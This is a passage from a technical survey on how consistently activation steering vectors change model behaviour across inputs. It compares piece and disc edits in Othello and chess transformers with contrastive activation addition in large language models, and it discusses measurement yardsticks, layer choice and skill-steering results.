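# How evenly steering vectors work across inputs, from chess and Othello models to large language models

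## Steering vectors and how their reliability is measured

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal activations while it runs, to change its output without changing its weights or input. Researchers have used steering vectors to make language models more or less sycophantic and more or less likely to refuse requests. They have also used them to make small networks trained on board game transcripts choose moves as if a piece had been removed or had changed colour.

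The board-game edits have worked in most of the positions tested, but results in large language models are less consistent. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism that faded once tests showed that the effect varied with the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. A vector can even push the behaviour in the intended direction on one prompt and in the opposite direction on another. Why the two settings differ is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because studies have defined success differently in each.

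### The residual stream and the addition

All the networks in this report are transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens. These are words or pieces of words in a language model, whole moves in the Othello network (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*), and single characters of the game record in the chess networks (Karvonen, 2024, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). The transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

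Each part computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every earlier layer. Its width ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The Othello and chess networks have 512 dimensions, while Llama 2 7B Chat, which is used in much of the steering literature, has 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

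Since the layers communicate by addition, a researcher can add something too:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at some layer and token position, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction.

Steering adds the same vector, $\alpha v$, to the stream at the point of insertion for every input. If a later layer reads the stream along some direction $w$, it gets $w \cdot x' = w \cdot x + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$, and the last term does not depend on $x$. So if the behaviour shifts a lot on one prompt and backwards on another, the difference must come from the original $x$ and from how the later layers, which are nonlinear, process the sum.

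### Two ways to find the direction

The more common way to make a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. Because a single pair gives a noisy vector, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Their method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), became the standard one.

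A CAA pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers filled in. For short-sightedness the question might offer ten dollars now or a hundred in a week. The researcher runs the model once with the letter of the short-sighted answer appended and once with the other letter, and records the residual stream at the letter each time. Over a dataset $D$ of questions $q$ with a matching answer $y^+$ and a non-matching answer $y^-$, the vector is

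$$v_{\text{CAA}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(q,\,y^+,\,y^-) \in D} \left[ a(q, y^+) - a(q, y^-) \right]$$

where $a$ stands for the activations at the chosen layer. The wording of the question is the same on both sides, so most of it ought to cancel. The letter itself does not cancel if "A" is always the short-sighted answer, which is why Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, shuffled the letters before extracting anything.

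The other recipe starts from a linear probe, a linear classifier that someone trains to read a property off the activations. With two classes the probe estimates the probability of the property as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that best fit labelled examples, and the researcher then sets $v = w$. The game studies do the same with more classes. For each square, Nanda and colleagues trained a probe with three outputs (mine, yours, empty), and Karvonen trained one with thirteen (six kinds of piece on each side, plus blank). Each output has its own weight vector. To delete a pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracts the vector for "my pawn on c2".

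Taking the difference between means and training a classifier, or probe, can produce different vectors. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) points out that the mean difference depends only on the average of each set of activations, while a probe also accounts for how the activations are spread around those averages. A probe can therefore separate sets that overlap along the line between their averages. A direction that is good for detecting a property may still be poor for steering it. When Karvonen steered a chess model's playing strength, vectors from averages outperformed vectors from probes in every test.

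Probe vectors and mean-difference vectors have both been used in games and in language models, so the choice of method probably doesn't explain the whole contrast between the two domains. Karvonen used both in chess, and Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used both on three language models. On two of those models, they found that a probe vector needed a strength $\alpha$ roughly twenty times larger than a mean-difference vector for a comparable effect, so a value of $\alpha$ means little outside the study it comes from.

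### Directions as concepts

Adding a direction makes sense only if the network stores the concept as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that it does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network tracks. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the activation is the sum $\sum_i f_i w_i$, where $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which all features work this way, from a weak one, in which some do. The weak version is hard to refute, but the strong version has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how one describes it. Linear probes did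 poorly at reading discs from the Othello network as black and white, but read them almost perfectly as "mine" and "yours". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

Superposition occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, and a network can use those if it tolerates some overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a change along one direction also changes the readings along directions that overlap it. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that had to fit five features into two dimensions, and when the features were rare enough, it arranged them as a regular pentagon. Increasing one of those features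 by 1 raises the reading along each of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the reading along each of the other two by 0.81. In thousands of dimensions, individual overlaps can be far smaller, though there may be many more of them. Overlapping features can still be recoverable. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count features as in superposition only if some decoder can recover each of them to a stated tolerance, and a nonlinear decoder can filter out interference that a linear one lets through.

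### Average effect, spread and damage

People who call a steering vector reliable may mean that it works on average, that it works on nearly every input, or that it leaves the rest of the output unchanged. A vector can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the other two.

Suppose two steering vectors are tested on the same ten inputs, with a score for the target behaviour. Vector A raises the score by 1 on every input. Vector B raises it by 3 on six inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other four.

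| | Inputs 1–6 | Inputs 7–10 | Average effect | Standard deviation | Inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0% |
| Vector B | +3 | −2 | +1 | 2.4 | 40% |

If a paper reported only the averages, the two vectors would look equally effective. A vector's effect can also vary widely without reversing on any input. For example, a vector that adds 10 on one input and nothing on the other nine also averages +1, and its standard deviation of 3 is larger than B's, but none of its effects are negative.

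The usual terms come from Tan and colleagues, who run each input at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, plot the behaviour score against the strength, and fit a straight line. They call the line's slope steerability. It can be computed from a dataset's average scores to measure the vector's average effect, or from one input's scores to measure the effect on that input. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning the vector moves its score the wrong way. On several of their datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Braun also uses the slope to summarise whole datasets, but counts an input as anti-steerable when steering at strength 1 lowers its score compared with no steering. The two definitions should usually agree, but they can differ on an input whose score rises and then falls as the strength grows.

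A vector that works evenly across inputs can still do a lot of damage to the model's output. Panickssery and colleagues found that the quality of free text fell at large strengths, so they kept to a smaller range. Their vectors made little difference to scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured side effects on fluency, task performance and safety for a wide range of steering methods, and found that the target effect and the side effects generally grow together as the strength goes up. Raising $\alpha$ on every input is therefore not an easy fix for a vector that is too weak on some, because it tends to increase the side effects on all of them.

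### What the effect is measured in

Even on a single input, the size of a steering effect depends on the units. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and steering raises the target answer's logit by 2 relative to the other's. A target answer that started at a probability of 0.50 ends at 0.88, and one that started at 0.01 ends at about 0.07. The effect is the same on both inputs in logits, but in probability it is 38 points on one and 6 on the other, which would make the vector look uneven.

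Tan and colleagues chose logits because they expected logits to vary more linearly with the activations. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) similarly models steering as a linear change in the log odds, which gives an S-shaped curve in probability. For a single input, the effect has the same sign in logits and in probability, since the probability always rises with the logit gap. The average effect over several inputs can differ in sign. Suppose one input starts at a probability of 0.01 and gains 2 logits, while another starts at 0.50 and loses 1. The average logit effect is +0.5, but the average probability falls by about 9 percentage points.

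The literature mostly uses three yardsticks, and they differ by more than units.

The game studies measure whether the model's moves are legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues take the model's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves after the edit, and count the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out over 1,000 cases. The unedited model averages about 2.7 of these errors per case, which serves as the baseline. Karvonen deletes a piece that the model was about to move, samples five moves, and reports the share that are legal without that piece. The unedited model already scores about 41% on this test, because many of its moves are legal on either board.

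Multiple-choice studies use the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. This is the most sensitive of the three measures and can detect a small shift in either direction on each input. It is also the narrowest, because it does not capture the vector's effect on the rest of the model's output.

Studies of free-text responses usually use another language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues have it label each response as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answers the prompt coherently). These labels agreed well with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which measures agreement beyond chance. Yang and colleagues' judge scores each response 0, 1 or 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them is zero.

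| Yardstick | Used by | Can it show a reversal on one input? | Does it register damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves on the edited board | Nanda and colleagues; Karvonen | Only as extra illegal moves | Partly, when other squares change too |
| Logit difference between two answers | Tan and colleagues; Braun | Yes, as a negative number | No |
| Judge's rating of free text | Fan and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Not if the concept was absent to begin with | Yes |

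The reversal column is the most worrying. Fan and colleagues sensibly leave out prompts where the unsteered response already shows the concept, so a push in the wrong direction can only leave the label at "under-steered". Suppose vector B were tested this way, and +3 were enough to make the concept appear. It would have six successes and four failures, and the failures would look like inputs on which the vector was too weak. Only the multiple-choice measure would show that the vector had pushed the model away from the concept on those inputs.

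### Three proposed explanations

Suppose the contrast between games and language survives all this. Three explanations for it are in play.

One possible explanation is scale. Karvonen's chess networks have 25 and 50 million parameters, while the Llama models on which Panickssery and colleagues tested CAA have 7 and 13 billion, at least 140 times as many. If scale is the explanation, steering should work less evenly in larger models of the same family.

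Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a model represents features along overlapping directions. A model of general text has to represent far more features than a model of one board game, so its directions may overlap more. Steering along one direction would then affect other features too, and how much this matters would depend on which of those features are active for a given prompt. If this explanation is right, steering should be more uneven where directions overlap more, regardless of model size.

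The remaining proposal is that steering works unevenly when its target is imprecisely defined. Sycophancy has no exact test, unlike the presence of a pawn on c2, which can be determined exactly in every position. Karvonen cautions that chess lacks the ambiguity of natural language. Tan and colleagues suggest that some of the behaviours they could not steer may be several separate behaviours inside the model. If so, one averaged vector would suit some prompts and not others, and steering towards a precisely defined target should work evenly even in a large language model.

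These proposals are compatible with one another. Two other explanations don't require the two kinds of model to differ in how evenly they respond to the same sort of edit. First, differences in measurement may create some of the contrast, since a logit difference exposes reversals that a legality score or a judge can miss. Second, the edits may also differ in kind. The network computes the contents of a square on the way to its move, whereas a trait such as sycophancy is a tendency in the output itself.

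## Editing the board state in Othello and chess models

The first board-state edits were in Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Changing one disc can therefore make moves legal or illegal several squares away, and a short program can list which ones. This allows a strict test in which a researcher edits the network's activations to change one square of the board they represent, leaves the input moves unchanged, and checks whether the network's next moves are legal on the changed board.

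### From gradient steps to a fixed vector

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network for this test, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave it no information about the board or the rules, but after training its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. OthelloGPT has eight layers and, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), 25.3 million parameters, about as many as the smaller of Karvonen's two chess networks.

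To flip a disc, Li and colleagues ran the network up to a chosen layer and then adjusted the residual stream at the latest move by gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is a small nonlinear probe that predicts the board from the activations, $B'$ is the board with the disc flipped, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction is from $B'$. They ran the next layer on the adjusted activations, adjusted its output too, and continued to the last layer. Because the gradient depends on $x$, every position gets its own change, so this is not yet a steering vector.

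Researchers tested the board-state edit on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 that can't. Without the edit, the network's top moves averaged 2.68 errors per position on the first set and 2.59 on the second, counting both illegal moves and legal moves it missed. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The impossible positions are the stricter test because the network can't have seen them in training.

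Nanda and colleagues then got the same result with a fixed vector. They added their linear probe's vector for the desired contents ("mine", "yours" or "empty") at every layer. Flipping a disc this way cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector cut it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11. The gradient method did no better even though it can adapt to each position, which suggests that the right change doesn't differ much from position to position.

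The vectors also worked late in the game, when the network might have relied less on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often arrives at the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may have shortcuts for endgames, when most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing 1,000 positions from after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network must still use the board there.

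Other groups have repeated the experiment. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant with different rules, and edited them by adding vectors at all eight layers with one fixed strength. Vectors from a probe for one game edited the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own vectors. This worked even for a pair of games whose vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67 (1 means the same direction), so the direction doesn't have to be exactly right. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) got close to zero errors on 1,000 positions, even when they changed several squares at once by adding the vectors together. But they picked the best strengths separately for each position, so their result is an upper limit on what a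 fixed vector can do.

### How many Othello positions came out right

All these figures are averages, and none of the Othello papers reports how much results varied between positions. Some give confidence intervals, but these measure the uncertainty in the average.

Even so, the averages are low enough to say a good deal about individual positions. Errors are whole numbers, so an average of 0.10 over 1,000 positions means 100 errors in total, and at least 90% of the positions had none. The true bound is tighter. The test compares the network's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal ones, so every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, and errors come in pairs. A faulty position has at least two. If the average is $\bar{e}$, then

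$$\text{share of positions without errors} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\bar{e}}{2}$$

and at least 95% of the flips were faultless. The same calculation works for the other experiments by Li and colleagues (the gradient edits) and by Nanda and colleagues (the vector edits).

| Edit to OthelloGPT | Errors without edit | Errors with edit | Faultless positions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flip, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 | 94% |
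| Gradient flip, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 | 97% |
| Vector flip | 2.72 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Vector erasure | 2.73 | 0.02 | 99% |
| Vector edit after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 | 94% |
| Subtracting "just flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 | 76% |

The last row shows the result of editing a different direction in OthelloGPT, which represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Nanda and colleagues subtracted this direction to make the network act as if the disc had kept its old colour. This worked much less well than setting the contents of the square directly.

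In some language datasets, almost half the inputs are anti-steerable. For the vector flips, the share is at most 5%, even if every faulty position is a reversal. Flipping a disc sometimes leaves the legal moves unchanged, and in those cases an edit that did nothing would count as a success. Lee and colleagues excluded such cases and still found almost no errors, so they probably don't explain much of the low error rate.

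The test hides differences in the size of the effect. An edit passes once the right moves rank above the wrong ones, and a larger effect doesn't raise the score. Suppose an illegal move has to fall by 4 logits to drop off the list. A vector that lowers it by 5 in one position and by 15 in another gets a perfect score in both. The Othello results therefore show that the edits succeed almost everywhere, but not that the effect is the same size on every input. Measuring the change in logits would test that.

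### Deleting pieces in chess

Chess is harder than Othello because it has twelve kinds of piece and more complicated rules, and because Karvonen trained the networks on 16 million games between humans, who don't choose their moves at random. The unedited networks still play legal moves at least 99.6% of the time, and the best probe for each classifies more than 99% of squares correctly.

Karvonen ran the deletion test on 5,000 positions, subtracting the piece's vector at four layers of the 8-layer network or five layers of the 16-layer one, and sampled five moves from each position. These are the shares of moves that were legal on each board:

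| Network | Edited board, before → after | Original board, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 41.0% → 90.4% | 99.8% → 81.8% |
| 16 layers, 50 million parameters | 40.5% → 92.0% | 99.9% → 85.4% |

A successful edit should lower the share of moves that are legal on the original board. Suppose the edit deletes a pawn on c2 and there is a queen on d3. The queen can now move to c2, which is illegal if the pawn is still there. A network that had only become less likely to move the pawn would score well on the edited board and lose nothing on the original one. In the smaller network, 90.4% of moves were legal on the edited board and 81.8% on the original, so at least 8.6% of all moves were legal only with the piece gone. For the larger network, the figure is at least 6.6%. The unedited networks play hardly any illegal moves, so the edit must have made them treat the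 square as empty. Part of the fall on the original board may still be damage, because some moves could have been illegal on both boards.

It is harder to tell how evenly the edits worked in chess than in Othello. Karvonen defines a successful edit as one after which all five moves are legal, but reports the share of individual moves that were legal. In the larger network, 8% of the 25,000 moves were illegal, or 2,000 moves across 5,000 positions. The share of positions where all five moves were legal could be anywhere from 60%, if each illegal move came from a different position, to 92%, if the illegal moves came five to a position. For the smaller network, the range is 52% to 90%.

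The bottom of that range is unlikely. The five moves are independent samples from the same probabilities, so if a position has a chance $p$ of producing a legal move, it has a chance $p^5$ of producing five. The average of $p^5$ over positions can't be lower than the fifth power of the average $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[p^5] \;\geq\; (\mathbb{E}[p])^5 = 0.92^5 \approx 0.66$$

The larger network should therefore have produced five legal moves in at least about 66% of positions, and the smaller one in at least 60%. The shares would equal these minimums only if every position had the same chance of an illegal move. It seems more plausible that illegal moves were concentrated in a few difficult positions. In that case, more positions had five legal moves, but the edits worked less evenly. Many of the failures seem to come from using the wrong strength, since Karvonen got about 98% legal moves by searching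 for a suitable strength each time.

### The spread over half a million edits

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) do report a spread in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer chess network with a 768-dimensional residual stream on 94 million online games. As in Karvonen's experiment, they deleted the piece that the network was most likely to move. But they added up the probability that the network gave to legal moves, which avoids the noise of sampling only a few.

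Over 498,058 edits, the average probability on legal options was 0.888, with a standard deviation of 0.19. In a separate run without edits, the average was 0.41 on the board with the piece removed. The edit is therefore strong on average, but the standard deviation is large for a quantity that can't go above 1. The figures would be about the same if three quarters of the edits worked perfectly and the rest left only 57% of the probability on legal options. Outright failure was less common, because with this average and standard deviation, at most 14% of edits could have left the probability at or below 0.41.

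The variation seems to have little to do with whether the vector changed the network's first choice. The piece that the edit was meant to delete remained the first choice in only 0.05% of cases with the probe vector, compared with 98.75% with a random vector of the same length. The probe vector's effect varied in how much probability remained on illegal options. Some of that probability may have stayed on the deleted piece as a second choice, and some may have gone to illegal moves by other pieces.

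Success also depended on the square. Edits to a black bishop did substantially worse on b7 than on b6, even though b7 had far more test cases. Across squares, Davis and colleagues found no correlation between the number of test cases and the success of the edits. They didn't compare each edited position with the same position before the edit, so their figures don't show how many edits lowered the probability on legal options.

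Davis and colleagues also tried vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. They made one set by training a probe on the SAE's features and another by subtracting average feature values. The paper's summary gives these edits a success rate of 41%, compared with 88% for ordinary probes. The unedited network also scores 41%, so the SAE edits did almost nothing. The SAE's features were probably missing some information about the board, as probes on them read at most 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for probes on the residual stream. Davis and colleagues suspect this is because an SAE is trained to rebuild the activations, so its features needn't correspond to pieces and squares, while a probe is trained on the correct board.

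A fixed vector's effect varies only with the activations it is added to, so it matters whether a network represents the same chess position in the same way when different moves led to it. Davis and colleagues collected sequences of moves that ended in identical positions and compared the activations. Their average cosine similarity was higher than that of random pairs by 0.04 before the first layer, 0.44 after the fifth and 0.70 after the last, so the history of the game matters less in later layers. Davis and colleagues conclude that the same edit should be valid whichever moves led to a position. This is reasonable, but the test shows only that the activations are more alike than those of random pairs. Nobody has yet applied one edit to the same position reached by different sequences of moves and compared the results.

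### Editing one layer or several

Nearly all the successful edits above act on several layers. Karvonen also edited the 8-layer chess network at one layer at a time, with a larger strength to compensate:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the edited board | Change from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
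| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The unedited network scores 41%. Editing just the last layer barely changes that score, and editing just the first or second layer lowers it. Only edits to the middle layers come close to the 90.4% of the multi-layer edit.

Li and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Othello, where they got the best results by starting at the fourth layer and continuing to the eighth. They suggest that the early layers don't yet represent the board reliably enough to edit, while an edit near the end changes the board but leaves the network too little computation to work out new moves from it. In one example, the probe showed the disc back in its old colour one layer after the edit unless they repeated the edit at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers. They suggest that later layers may still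 use information that earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the network may compensate for the edit, as some language models do after researchers disable a part.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested how the effect of single-layer edits depends on the board position. They chose two possible next moves in a game, played one, and edited the activations at a single layer to match the board the other would have produced. They measured how closely the network's logits resembled those it produces after the other move. Across 50 games, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although the probe decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

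This is the most direct evidence that Othello edits can be uneven, because the same procedure works at move 10 and weakens later. It is hard to reconcile with the 0.112 errors that Nanda and colleagues found after move 30, unless editing every layer compensates for the weakness of each edit. The measures also differ, and the logits can be some distance from their target even when the right moves still rank highest.

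Language-model studies usually add a CAA vector at one layer, so part of the contrast between games and language could come from this difference in procedure. In chess, using a single layer lowers the result only from 90.4% to 85.5% if the researcher picks the best layer, but much further otherwise.

### Side effects and poorly learned boards

Even a successful deletion can disturb the rest of the board. After Karvonen removed a pawn from c2, the probe no longer detected it there, but the other pawns also became less distinct in the probe's output. Li and colleagues tried to prevent such effects in Othello by penalising changes to the other 63 squares. The penalty didn't clearly help. The average error was 0.22 without it and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

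A network can also learn the board too poorly for the edits to work. Li and colleagues trained a second OthelloGPT with the same architecture on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by humans. Its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the original. According to Karvonen, editing this network with the same techniques worked poorly. Karvonen suspected that the collection was too small and trained a chess model on about 120 times as many human games. The edits worked on that model, so human play by itself is evidently not the problem.

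This failure doesn't fit any of the three main explanations for uneven steering in language models well. The two Othello networks are the same size, and the contents of a square are equally well defined in both. Both have the same number of dimensions for representing the same board, though nobody has compared how much their directions overlap. The most likely difference is how well each network learned the variable that the edit targets. Even when a network has learned to represent the board, edits may not change its moves. Hazineh and colleagues found that a one-layer Othello network plays legal moves about 95% of the time and that a linear probe can read the board from its activations, but editing that representation has no effect on its moves. A four-layer network responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did.

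Adding something to a network's world model may be easier than removing it. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained two networks of about 19 million parameters to find paths through small mazes, with each maze given as a list of connections between cells. They used an SAE to find features for individual connections. Raising a feature to its highest observed value to add a connection worked more often than setting it to zero to remove one.

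In one of the two networks, however, every removal failed because the descriptions of these mazes had one more connection than the network could handle, so it couldn't solve them even before the edit. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes mainly from the other network. The board-game models don't clearly show the same asymmetry. Erasing Othello discs worked better than flipping them, but Nanda and colleagues erased a disc by adding the vector for "empty", so both edits were additions. In chess, Karvonen got better results by only subtracting the vector for the piece than by also adding the vector for a blank square.

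### Changing the rules instead of the board

Besides the contents of squares, Chawla and colleagues steered information about which game is being played. Their mixed networks have to infer the game from the moves, and many openings are legal in both games. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. When the moves so far fitted both this variant and standard Othello, the network gave standard Othello 48% of the total probability on moves legal in only one of the games. Steering the few components that carry information about the game lowered this share to 1%, but steering in the opposite direction raised it only to 68%.

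In another variant, trapped discs disappear from the board. A single vector, added at the second or third layer, moved the network's predictions about 75% of the way towards the variant's rules early in the game, but only about 30% of the way by move 30. The evidence for standard Othello in the input grows with every move that fits its rules, while the vector and the target stay the same. Both sets of rules are as exactly defined as the contents of a square, and the network is no larger than OthelloGPT. After about move 12, a game that still fits both sets of rules is so unlikely to come from the variant that the network's training data would have included almost no such examples.

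## Steering playing strength and strategy in chess models

Strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position, so a network that predicts the next character of a human game record does better if it can estimate how strong the players are. Playing strength affects moves throughout a game, so it resembles the traits that researchers steer in language models more than the presence of a pawn on c2 does.

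### A vector for playing strength

Karvonen looked for an estimate of player strength in the same two chess networks used for the board-state edits. Chess players have Elo ratings; an intermediate player might be rated 1200 and a local champion 2100. In the 16-layer network, a linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in a network with random weights.

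To build a skill vector, Karvonen averaged the residual stream between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by high-rated players and subtracted the corresponding average for 2,000 games by low-rated players. This method is contrastive activation addition with whole games in place of paired answers. Karvonen then added the vector at several layers and at every character of the game record while the network played the chess engine Stockfish at level 0 (roughly 1300 Elo). He ran 5,000 games for each setting and counted a draw as half a win. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves.

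Win rates can't go above 100%, so a gain from 70% is hard to compare with a gain from 17%. The Elo system has a formula for this, which converts a score $s$ into a rating difference:

$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{s}{1-s}$$

This is the log odds in other units. The last two columns apply it to Karvonen's win rates.

| Network and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted | Change when added, in Elo | Change when subtracted, in Elo |
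|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% | +23 | −492 |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% | +232 | −202 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% | +36 | −491 |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% | +155 | −279 |

In the larger network, adding the vector helped ten times as much after random moves as from the normal start, even when measured in Elo. Subtracting it hurt more from the normal start than after random moves. The gain from 69.6% to 72.3% is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, though Karvonen reports the best result from a search over layers and strengths.

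Karvonen argues that a record with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so a network trained to continue records plays weak moves. The skill probe supported this, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the vector would then correct the network's mistaken estimate of the players' skill. There is little to correct in games from the normal start, since the average training game was at 1690 Elo, which Karvonen puts above the network's own ability.

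The idea also explains the effects of subtracting the vector, if the network's play stops responding to the skill estimate at either end of its range. A normal game would start near the top of that range, so subtracting the vector could weaken play much more than adding it could strengthen play. A game with random moves would start much lower, with more room to improve and less to get worse. The same vector would therefore have different effects depending on where the activations already were.

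There are some reasons for caution. The probe was trained on human games, so its output on games with random moves may partly reflect how unusual those games are. Karvonen also used different layers for the two directions (11 to 15 for adding and 1 to 15 for subtracting, in the larger network), so a gain and a loss in the same row don't come from the same edit with its sign flipped. For skill vectors taken from probes, Karvonen reported additions only on random starts and subtractions only on normal ones. If the settings for the averaged vector came from the same kind of search, it would have favoured the two large effects. That could exaggerate the contrast, though probably not by a factor of ten.

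Karvonen reports only win rates over each set of 5,000 games, not the vector's effects on individual games or positions. The vector may have made some moves worse even where it raised the win rate.

### Changing the rating on a fixed board

Karvonen's two kinds of game differ in both their positions and the apparent skill of the players. The Maia networks predict human moves and take the players' ratings as an input, so a researcher can keep the board fixed and change only the rating.

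In the newest of them, Maia-3, the rating enters along a straight line. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe how the network learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them in proportion. For a rating $k$, this comes to

$$e_k = e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\,(e_{\text{strong}} - e_{\text{weak}})$$

The network receives such a vector for each player, attached to each of the 64 squares. Raising a rating by 100 points therefore adds the same small vector to the input, whatever the position or starting rating. Unlike with a steering vector, Maia-3 learned to respond to this one during training. Monroe and colleagues report how well Maia-3 predicts human moves at different ratings, but not how changing the rating affects its predictions in individual positions.

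Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied moves that fork the king and queen, meaning that one piece attacks both at once. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and tracked which parts of Maia-3 these moves depended on. At each rating, Litman removed the network's 128 attention heads one at a time, recorded how much the move's logit changed, and used those changes to calculate the average depth of the heads that mattered.

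The average depth increased for every kind of move, but by different amounts. Over the full rating range, it rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks, by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces, and by 0.22 to 0.29 for the best alternative move in the same positions. Equal steps in rating also had unequal effects. For rook forks, the average depth rose from 3.13 to 3.41 over the first 400 points and from 3.59 to 3.63 over the last 400, although both steps add the same vector. The same kind of levelling-off would explain Karvonen's results, and here it occurs in a network trained to use the vector.

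Depth describes where in the network the computation happens, and that can change without changing the move the network prefers. Litman's figures for depth are averages with confidence intervals, but the preferred move can be compared by position. The fork was the network's first choice at all 19 ratings in 368 of 500 knight positions and 238 of 500 rook positions. The preferred move therefore stayed the same across 1,800 rating points in roughly three quarters of the knight positions and half of the rook positions.

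### Promoting chess concepts at different ratings

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, steered the previous network, Maia-2, at different ratings. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and finds the best move when given a high one. Then they used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with a relevant chess concept, such as a threat to a particular piece, and amplified those features. These are the shares of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move:

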